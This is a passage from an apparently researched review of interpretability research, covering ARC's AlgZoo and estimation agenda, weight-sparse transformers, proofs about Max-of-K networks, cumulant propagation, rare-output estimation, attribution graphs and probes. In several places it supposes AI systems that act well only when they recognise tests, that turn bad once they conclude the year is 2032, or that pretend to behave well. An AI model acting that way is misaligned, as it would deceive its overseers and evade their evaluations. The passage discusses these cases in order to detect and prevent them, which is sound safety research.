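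Researchers have reverse-engineered a network with over 200,000 weights, while one with 432 remains unsolved, partly because the goals differed. Nanda and colleagues identified an algorithm and confirmed that the larger network uses it, while ARC wants an explanation that also accounts for the network's mistakes. The larger network's task, modular addition, is also very regular, and the same few waves appear in all of its weights. ARC knows of this work and still doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks. It argues that doing so is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, which can easily perform the same tasks.

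### Training networks to be easier to read

The five neurons that ARC decoded had few strong connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to give a whole language model this property. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero. When each neuron has only a few connections, a concept cannot easily be spread across many parts of the network.

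To test whether this helped, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do it with all the others frozen at their average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with ordinary, mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well overall. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

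Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match frontier models. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to interpret, but they could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a larger successor.

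Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, spending about a day on each. One predicts whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects open brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and closes two brackets if the average is above a threshold. A circuit like this should fail on long lists, because extra tokens lower the average. If each open bracket counts as 1, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100.

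The full model did make this mistake on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The full model also closed two brackets instead of one when the researchers put unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. These are good examples of using a mechanism to predict behaviour on untested inputs, but Gao and colleagues predicted which inputs would cause errors and did not derive a failure rate from the weights.

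### Are the small circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was less consistent on one of three tasks. But the search could also find circuits that were not there. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a male name and an action with "is", and a female name and an action with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 components for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

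Some components also changed their function once the search had removed the rest of the model. For example, one detected questions in the isolated circuit but not in the full model. In another test, Drori searched for circuits that choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, using only prompts where the names had opposite genders. A circuit can pass this test by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, but this method fails when both names have the same gender. Of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit that met the target, and many of these circuits failed completely on same-gender prompts. The original model answered 81% of the same-gender prompts correctly, so an engineer who relied on one of the failing circuits would have wrongly predicted that the model would fail too.

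Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori also set the removed components to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average values, and this difference may matter. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but that these would have contained around 100 components for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search by studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters. For example, one weight matters at the words "import" and "from" in Python code. To test a rule on new text, they switch the weight on only where the rule applies and check whether this restores most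 of the lost performance. They also do the reverse.

By Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model passed, as did 9.6% from Drori's sparse model. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. The models ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote the rules, but the percentages on a less strict measure varied by up to about 30 points, so the figures are rough. Some weights may also have functions that such simple rules cannot express. Most of the nonzero weights in the most legible model still have no verified description. The verified rules describe only when a weight matters, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave open what the weights compute and whether the rules hold under distribution shift.

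### Does a legible network avoid the difficulty?

Making activations sparse may be a more efficient way to make a network understandable than making weights sparse. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Given a description of a neuron, a language model was right 87% of the time about whether new snippets would activate it, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Across their models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss the same.

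The explanations are still incomplete. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons are enough to give "eat" 95% of its usual probability. But with those 11 switched off, "eat" still keeps 20% of its usual probability, so other neurons can partly produce the same prediction.

A legible network could instead help to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained small sparse models alongside a dense one, together with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker on a second task. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) skip the extra model and approximate each table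 of weights W in an existing network as a product AB of two sparse tables. They have done this for all the attention and MLP tables in GPT-2 small, after some further training, and for a single table in a model with 27 billion parameters. But AB only approximates W, so these explanations also have to account for accumulated error, the problem that stopped ARC.

Researchers can also use legible networks to check the tools they use on ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues knew which neurons made up each MLP's output, so they could test whether a sparse autoencoder would recover them. They gave the autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the features it found had an average similarity of only 0.47 to the real ones. A transcoder, which learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, reached 0.71.

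Building legible networks therefore seems to help with one of ARC's three obstacles, the dense connections, but so far it is too inefficient to use for the most capable models. It doesn't remove the approximation errors, and Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. An informative test would be to apply ARC's challenge to a sparse model by deriving from the weights how often the bracket circuit fails on lists of each length, then comparing the result with the measured rate. Nobody appears to have tried this yet.

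## Can knowledge of a mechanism be turned into a proof or a numerical estimate?

Almost every explanation described so far leaves out part of what the network does. To get a failure rate from one, a researcher has to assume something about the missing part. In a proof, the researcher allows for the worst it could do, so the result is a guarantee. For an estimate, they usually treat it as random, so the result is a best guess that may need revising.

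### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote proofs about small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers, a task called Max-of-K. They mostly studied K = 4, with whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 networks from different random starting weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

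The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number smaller by 1, and copies what it attends to into the output. If the input is 12, 7, 40, 38, the 40 gets about 12 times as much attention as the 38 and vastly more than the other two, so the output is mostly a copy of 40.

Each theorem states that a network's average accuracy is at least some number b. The proof consists of a program that calculates b from the weights and an argument that the program never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the program. A program that always returns 0 gives a valid but useless guarantee. A program that runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives the exact accuracy, but adding one more number to each input sequence makes the proof at least 64 times as long.

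Knowing the mechanism allows shortcuts in the proof. Because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could show that if a network is right on certain simple sequences, it must also be right on mixtures of them. For the input 12, 7, 40, 38, it is enough to check sequences that combine 40 and 38 with copies of either 12 or 7. The program then only has to check combinations of up to three different numbers, however long the sequence is. The shortest proofs also use the fact that the attention head gives little weight to numbers well below the largest. The program groups these numbers together and assumes the worst case among them.

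| What the program does | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average over 151 networks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Checks combinations of up to three numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also groups the small numbers together | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9% without a trick for handling variables that appear in more than one term. Suppose we want the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimizing each term separately is quick, but it lets y take two different values at once, so the answer can be far too low. If g depends mostly on y, we can move its average for each y into the first term, and the inconsistency then lowers the answer only slightly.

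Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and confirmed that the approach carried over to four values of K. They measured how much each strategy left unexplained by counting the values it still had to read off from the network. A proof that runs every input through the network leaves about 2³⁰ such values, while the shorter proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹⁴. Writing a shorter proof therefore required more understanding of the network. The shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees because their simplifications of the network were slightly inaccurate. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that matched the simplified description more closely, so the tightness of a bound can be used to test how faithful an explanation is.

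However, even the better of the two shortened proofs is far from tight. It guarantees an error rate below about 4.7%, while the real rate is 0.08%, almost 60 times lower. The average network would meet a requirement of less than 1% error, but this proof could not show it.

### How small errors spoil a proof

A transformer's attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights together. In these networks, the resulting table has one dominant pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, so a program can replace the table with that pattern with very little error. Simplifying each of the original tables before multiplying them would take even less computation, and each simplification also introduces only a small error. But Gross and colleagues had no account of how these errors interact, so they had to allow for the worst possible combination. The resulting limit on the total error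 was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

If 100 components each add an error of up to 0.01, the total could be as large as 1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. Researchers can measure this cancellation in a particular network, but to use it in a proof, they would have to prove it without doing the full calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors don't build up.

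This is a serious problem for large networks, which have many more places for errors to combine. Even in the single-layer Max-of-K networks, Gross and colleagues could not find a much shorter way to verify the part that copies numbers. They suggest seeking guarantees about the typical case instead of the worst case. ARC, which funded their project, had already begun working on a framework for this.

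### Best guesses that arguments can change

Mathematicians often estimate things they cannot prove. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the example of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we know of no connection between x being prime and x + 2 being prime, we can multiply the two probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)² pairs. We may then notice that when x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Together with the other known corrections, this raises the estimate by about 30%.

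The method can also fail completely. It gives the same first estimate for pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Without a proof, there could always be another connection that nobody has noticed.

A heuristic estimator would be a program that does this kind of reasoning. It takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a best guess for X in light of them, whereas a proof checker only accepts or rejects a purported proof of a statement. By default the estimator assumes that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y], where E stands for the average, until an argument shows a connection between X and Y. Christiano and colleagues list six properties a good estimator should have. For example, its guesses should be consistent with proofs, and repeating an argument should not change them. They knew of no estimator with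 all six.

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) add that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. Before any digits are calculated, the best estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Learning that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and once all 20 digits are known it is 78. If this fall had been predictable, the first estimate should have been lower.

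They also found that this requirement can be too demanding. For one estimation problem, involving products of correlated random numbers, they proved that computing a certain kind of estimator that meets a precise version of the requirement is #P-hard. That makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. This suggests that the ideal estimator may be infeasible to compute, though it doesn't rule out useful approximations.

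### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more concrete goal of doing at least as well as random sampling. Random sampling is the simplest way to estimate a network's average output, and involves running the network on random inputs and taking the mean. ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduces the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate (one deduced from the network's structure) can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of compute, given suitable advice about the network.

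Let M_θ be a network with architecture M and weights θ. Its input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. For example, c might fix the topic of a prompt while x varies the wording, and the aim is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. The principle states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for all weights θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ, for which the following hold at every tolerance ε > 0:

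1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

The first condition allows the estimator about as much compute as running the network 1/ε² times, or 10,000 times if ε is 0.01. The second requires its squared error, averaged over contexts, to be no larger than the squared error from that many random samples. ARC included the context because an explanation could simply contain the answer if there were only one average to estimate, but it is too small to hold the answers for every possible context.

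The third condition is the least precise, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, gives the working rule that an estimator should never assume unexamined behaviour is like examined behaviour. Suppose the default estimate of a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return only 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because it has found no structural reason for the network to output 1 on any other input. If the network does always output 1, a mechanistic explanation must identify the structural reason.

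This rule excludes evidence that most people would find convincing. ARC's reason is that a model might behave well on every test because it can recognise tests, and its behaviour on tested inputs would then be a poor guide to its behaviour on others.

ARC supports the principle with an intuition rather than a proof. It imagines a circuit with 100 true-or-false inputs whose average output appears to be 0.5 but is really 0.49, a difference that sampling would reveal after about 10,000 runs. A gap that large can't be an accident, so some structure in the circuit must cause it. The circuit's parts may depend on one another in a way that the explanation can describe. Alternatively, only 10 of the inputs may matter, and the circuit may happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then list those inputs, and the estimator can check every combination. The argument assumes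 that every large deviation of this kind has a short explanation.

The principle states only that an explanation exists, which is little use to an engineer who cannot find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain", in which a second algorithm monitors the network's training and builds the explanation as training proceeds. This algorithm would take about as long as the training itself, roughly doubling the total computation.

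ARC also expects mechanistic estimates to do much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure. Suppose a disaster requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities from about 3 million samples in total and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the disaster directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

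### Calculating an average without running the network

A single neuron shows how a calculation can replace sampling. Suppose its input z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and it outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The average output is

E[ReLU(z)] = ∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.399σ.

The formula is exact and takes almost no time to evaluate. If we use samples instead, each draw of ReLU(z) has variance σ²(1/2 − 1/(2π)) ≈ 0.341σ², so the standard error after N draws is about 0.584σ/√N. Reducing this to 0.001σ takes roughly 340,000 draws.

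If a network's inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, every neuron in its first layer fits this description, with σ² equal to the sum of the neuron's squared weights. The second layer is harder to analyse. Its neurons add up the first layer's outputs, which are not normally distributed and are correlated because they depend on the same inputs. Finding the second layer's average output therefore requires more than the first layer's averages.

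Cumulants supply this information. The first-order cumulants of a set of random quantities are their means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. The third- and higher-order cumulants measure how far the quantities depart from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. Cumulant propagation calculates them one layer after another:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Here every variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
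2. At each table of weights W, work out the cumulants of the weighted sums. Means μ become Wμ, covariances Σ become WΣWᵀ, and the higher orders follow the same pattern. This step adds no error.
3. At each nonlinear function, replace the function with a polynomial that approximates it well for the inputs it is likely to receive. Use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants of the outputs, up to some maximum order K. This step is approximate.
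4. Repeat until the last layer, and return the estimated means.

In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many weakly related signals, so its input is close to normally distributed and the cumulants that the method drops are small. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. Tracking means and covariances (K = 2) takes about as much computation as running n samples, but gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/n² instead of 1/n.

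The simplest version of the method doesn't become more accurate as networks get wider. The covariance between two different neurons is usually small, but a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, and the polynomial approximation handles these self-correlation terms badly, so Wu and colleagues had to treat them separately. When they removed this correction and another for odd K, the error stopped shrinking with width.

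### How much faster it is, and when

For a mean squared error of O(ε²), Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm runs in time O(n/ε²), while sampling takes O(n²/ε²). For large n, it is therefore faster by a factor proportional to the width. The theorem has several conditions:

- The network is an MLP with a fixed number of layers, and its width tends to infinity.
- Its weights are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, and so are its inputs.
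- Its nonlinear functions are polynomials. The researchers expect to be able to extend the proof to others, and their experiments mostly used ReLU.
- The required squared error is small, at most proportional to 1/n², but doesn't shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

The algorithm estimates a particular network's average output from its weights. The guarantee covers only the average error over all random choices of weights, so the error on an occasional network could still be large.

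In experiments on networks of width 256, Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with those from about 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, their best algorithms were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four, they were mostly 10 to 100 times as efficient, and in some cases more than 100 times. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The gain in running time is smaller, because the current implementation spends most of its time on minor steps that hardly affect the count.

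The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks so that the average output became the probability of a number exceeding 3. They gave their algorithm about as much compute as 5,695 samples would use. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that many samples could detect. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than that limit.

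AIcrowd, which runs machine learning competitions, has since launched a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to improve on these methods. According to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the prizes total at least $100,000. A contestant who blogs as jamesrahenry describes networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, so the contest focuses on depths at which the published method fails. In September 2026, another contestant reported that ARC's baseline methods had errors over 100 times larger than those of the leading entries. That would be rapid progress on deep networks, but the networks in the contest still have random weights.

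### Rare outputs of trained language models

The evidence from trained networks is less encouraging. As described earlier, Wu and Hilton tested ways of estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in small transformers, to see whether looking inside the model would help. They used too few runs to observe most of those outputs directly. The "catastrophe" in their experiments was a harmless event in which the model gave its highest score to a particular token chosen at random, such as "tree".

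Wu and Hilton compared two approaches, one of which was importance sampling. This method draws inputs from a different distribution, chosen to make the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change. If the output appears only when a prompt contains a certain word, and one prompt in a million does, a tester can put the word in half of the prompts and count each occurrence of the output as 2 × 10⁻⁶ of an occurrence. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find which tokens made the output more likely.

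The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from its activations. In the best version, the researchers split each final activation into a piece along a direction that favours the target token and a piece containing everything else. They then combined every piece of the first kind with every piece of the second and counted how often the combinations would produce the target. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and a sorting trick avoids examining each one. The method treats the two pieces as independent, but Parulekar and Liu point out that the procedure only makes them uncorrelated, so any remaining dependence can bias the estimate.

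Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling and activation extrapolation were both more accurate than ordinary sampling. Importance sampling, a cleverer way of choosing test inputs, was more accurate than activation extrapolation, which relies on the model's internal activity. This is only weak evidence against mechanistic estimates in general, because activation extrapolation uses just the last layer and contains no account of how the model computes its answer. Hilton (2025) said in a talk on the work, *Low probability estimation*, that he hoped for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers.

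Hilton also explained why better testing might not be enough. Suppose a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, testers would have to simulate 2032 convincingly, and a capable model might notice inconsistencies in their fake news articles. An estimator could instead work with a distribution of articles in which details such as the president's name vary at random. If three neurons each respond to one of these details, and the bad behaviour occurs when all three are active, a program that found this structure could estimate the probability of the bad behaviour even if nobody had found an article that triggers it. The developer could then train the model to lower the estimate. No existing method can produce such an estimate for a realistic model.

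### From random weights to trained ones

Training makes the problem much harder, because it selects weights that work together. The approximations in cumulant propagation depend on the high-order cumulants being small. ARC has studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Even there, it does not expect cumulant propagation to work, since training can make the high-order cumulants the largest. ARC has instead worked on explanations that contain a compressed description of the function the network has learned. By late 2025 it reported substantial progress on this narrow case, but no complete solution.

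Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, adjusting its weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two without running either on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random. They note that Fischer and colleagues (2022) had already trained small image classifiers on a similar principle, using only means and covariances. These results show that useful estimates are possible for some trained networks, but not that such estimates would match sampling in general.

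*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction, which establishes a first case and then shows how to get from each case to the next. Random networks are part of the first case, and ARC expects the step to trained networks to be much more difficult. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example in which an estimator needs advice about structure, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC's unsolved AlgZoo networks, which are trained and have a few hundred weights, are examples where an estimator needs such advice.

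A result from cryptography may also limit what anyone can learn from a finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than which outputs it gives for which inputs. If somebody scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them would in practice reveal no more than running the network. This is one reason ARC wants to record structure as training creates it. Even if that works, it might not help a company that downloads a finished model without a record of its training.

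### Christiano's two bets

ARC wants to use these estimates to make powerful AI systems safe. It plans to monitor a model's training, turn the structure that appears into advice for an estimator, estimate how often the model would act catastrophically, and train the model to minimise that estimate. This could catch behaviour that never occurs in testing. ARC would also need a precise definition of a catastrophe and a way to handle real users' inputs, and it has spent little time on either. A related idea is to detect when a model produces a good-looking output for the wrong reasons. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes this work as mostly on hold, because nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise conjecture.

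As mentioned earlier, Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, is betting that good explanations exist and that finding them is practical. He thinks the first bet is very likely to pay off, given the record of mathematicians and physicists. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. If gradient descent can find a network that does something interesting, perhaps a similar search can find out why the network does it. Christiano gives this less than even odds. ARC had already named the search for explanations as a natural candidate for the main technical risk in an earlier post, the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*

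Christiano puts the chance of ARC achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. Those goals are to find explanations automatically for models trained on real data, and to use them to answer questions that cannot be answered by sampling. He thinks this is worth attempting because success would greatly reduce the risk of AI systems taking over, and because other methods may fail together. If the project is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. These are personal judgements, and the history of mathematics is a loose guide to networks with trillions of weights.

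### The objections of a former colleague

David Matolcsi worked on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of the agenda. He then published three posts about its difficulties, and ARC recommends them to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. He accepts that ARC may discover something useful along the way, but doubts that the full plan will work.

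Matolcsi's main worry is about facts that a model learns from its data. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so nothing inside the model can fully explain why the completion is right. An explanation therefore has to include some facts like this without justifying them. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a basic fact, it gives no protection against a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi did not see how to decide which facts can be left unjustified.

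Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. When Matolcsi was there, the researchers thought an explanation might have to take even some logical facts as given, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. They now aim to explain everything that follows from computation alone. Given a chess-playing network and a fixed opponent, an estimator should deduce how much losing the queen lowers the network's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing games. Only facts about the outside world would go unexplained, and the explanation should use the simplest ones available, such as "Obama follows Barack" rather than "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

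Matolcsi also worried that a search that rewards deep explanations might use up its budget before reaching the part of the model that matters for safety. If a model had learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but had never connected the two, the search might use its whole budget rediscovering gravity. He thought that specifying what the search should prioritise was both necessary and extremely hard. Christiano answers that the current plan no longer needs such priorities for explaining the model. An explanation roughly as large as the model would describe all of its learned structure, and the estimator would handle unimportant details by using more compute on them. He concedes that a similar problem remains in deciding which facts about the data to include.

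These replies make the goal clearer but, as Christiano acknowledges, also more ambitious. ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling something a basic fact. It still has to separate what a model computes from what it has learned about the world, and in a language model the same weights may encode both. In an earlier exchange, an ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application to AI safety can avoid this question.

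Tool use poses another difficulty, because the success rate of a model that runs code and searches the web depends on the code interpreter and on what other people have written. Matolcsi doubted that an explanation drawn from the model's weights could cover these. Christiano suggests that ARC use ordinary machine learning to learn a separate description of the environment, then combine it with the explanation of the model. ARC cannot yet explain networks in purely computational settings, such as a Python interpreter, but he thinks it could test this approach quickly once it can.

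## How well do findings inside large language models predict what they will do?

Nobody can yet derive a large language model's failure rate from its weights, but an explanation that leaves out most of the model might still predict some of its behaviour. A fair test of a finding is whether it predicts behaviour that the researchers did not use to reach it. The finding should also beat a behavioural baseline, which is the best forecast someone could make without looking inside the model, by running it, reading its answers and seeing how much probability it gives them.

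*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) uses an example from machine translation, where a model has to choose the gender of a word. The model's internals can be read as using a person's profession as a proxy for gender or as representing gender directly. Both readings hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, so an engineer can only tell which one to act on by testing their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

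### Tracing one answer through a model

In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for drawing attribution graphs. These are diagrams of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used the method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The method has four steps:

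1. Train a replacement for the model's MLPs. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, which reproduces the MLPs' outputs using a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the original model on the prompt. Hold the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) at the values they took in that run, and add correction terms wherever the replacement's outputs are wrong.
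3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention held fixed, the contribution of feature s to feature t is a_s × w_st, where a_s is how active s is and w_st is a fixed weight. The total input to t is the sum of these contributions and the corrections.
4. Remove the weak links and group features that have similar meanings.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital city. Together these features raise the score of "Austin". A weaker link runs from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

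The graph describes the replacement model, and the original might work differently, so the researchers intervened on the original. They suppressed the Texas features and inserted the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Inserting features for other places made it answer with their capitals.

This is a real forecast, because the researchers had drawn the graph from an unedited run, but it is about how an edited model behaves. An engineer can't use the graph to predict which other states' capitals the model will get wrong, but can find out by asking the model. The researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only part of the mechanism. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model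 drew on one word and not another.

A later study of the same model came closer to predicting behaviour on new inputs. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examined how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. The researchers noticed that attention heads involved in the count could also respond to certain symbols from computer code. When they inserted such symbols into ordinary text, the model misjudged the length of the line. Few testers would have thought to look for this specific failure, which the researchers found by inspecting attention patterns. They also inserted 180 different two-character sequences, and only a minority, many of them related to code, substantially disrupted the count.

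### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

By early 2025 researchers had begun to check whether the learned features used in attribution graphs and most applications of sparse autoencoders improve on simpler methods in practical tasks. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts from a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe did this almost perfectly, including on kinds of prompt that it had not seen in training. Probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, even when they fitted the training data well. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and later moved towards a more pragmatic style of interpretability.

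Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They focused on conditions in which good features ought to help, such as few examples, wrong labels or a distribution shift. Sparse autoencoder probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods and choosing whichever method looked best for each dataset did not consistently improve results. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford, mentions a similar result on AxBench, a benchmark for finding concepts in models and steering models towards them, where sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines.

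One plausible reason is that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, so a probe that reads only its features has less information than one that reads the original activations. The features are also unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and found that the autoencoders learned different features.

The linear probes that performed best also read the model's activations, so these results don't favour purely behavioural testing. Probes are useful when the developer has labelled examples of what to look for. But the model may not use the information that a probe finds, in which case the probe's forecasts could fail on new inputs.

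### Predicting which answers are wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether information that the model does use makes for better forecasts. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. After changing the form of the questions, they tried to predict which of its answers were wrong. There were five tasks:

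- finding the name that is not repeated in a sentence
- judging whether a price falls within a range
- naming the country a city is in
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books

Earlier research had identified at least part of a mechanism for each task. For the first task, the model has an internal signal for whether the unrepeated name came first or second in the sentence. Huang and colleagues located this signal in a small part of the model's activations, using only questions the model had answered correctly. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, then checks whether the model's answer to a new question depended on the same signal.

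Suppose the new sentence mentions Li Bai and Du Fu, then has Li Bai give someone a drink, and the model answers "Du Fu", the second name. The researchers take an older sentence that the model got right, in which Mary and John are at work and John gives someone a book. They run the model on it again, but replace the position signal with the one from the new sentence:

r = (I − P) r_old + P r_new

Here r_old and r_new are the activations from the two sentences, I leaves a vector unchanged, and P keeps only the part that carries the signal. If the model reached "Du Fu" through its usual mechanism, the edited run should give the second name, "John", instead of "Mary". The researchers repeat this with several older sentences. The more often the edited run gives the expected name, the more likely they judge the new answer to be correct.

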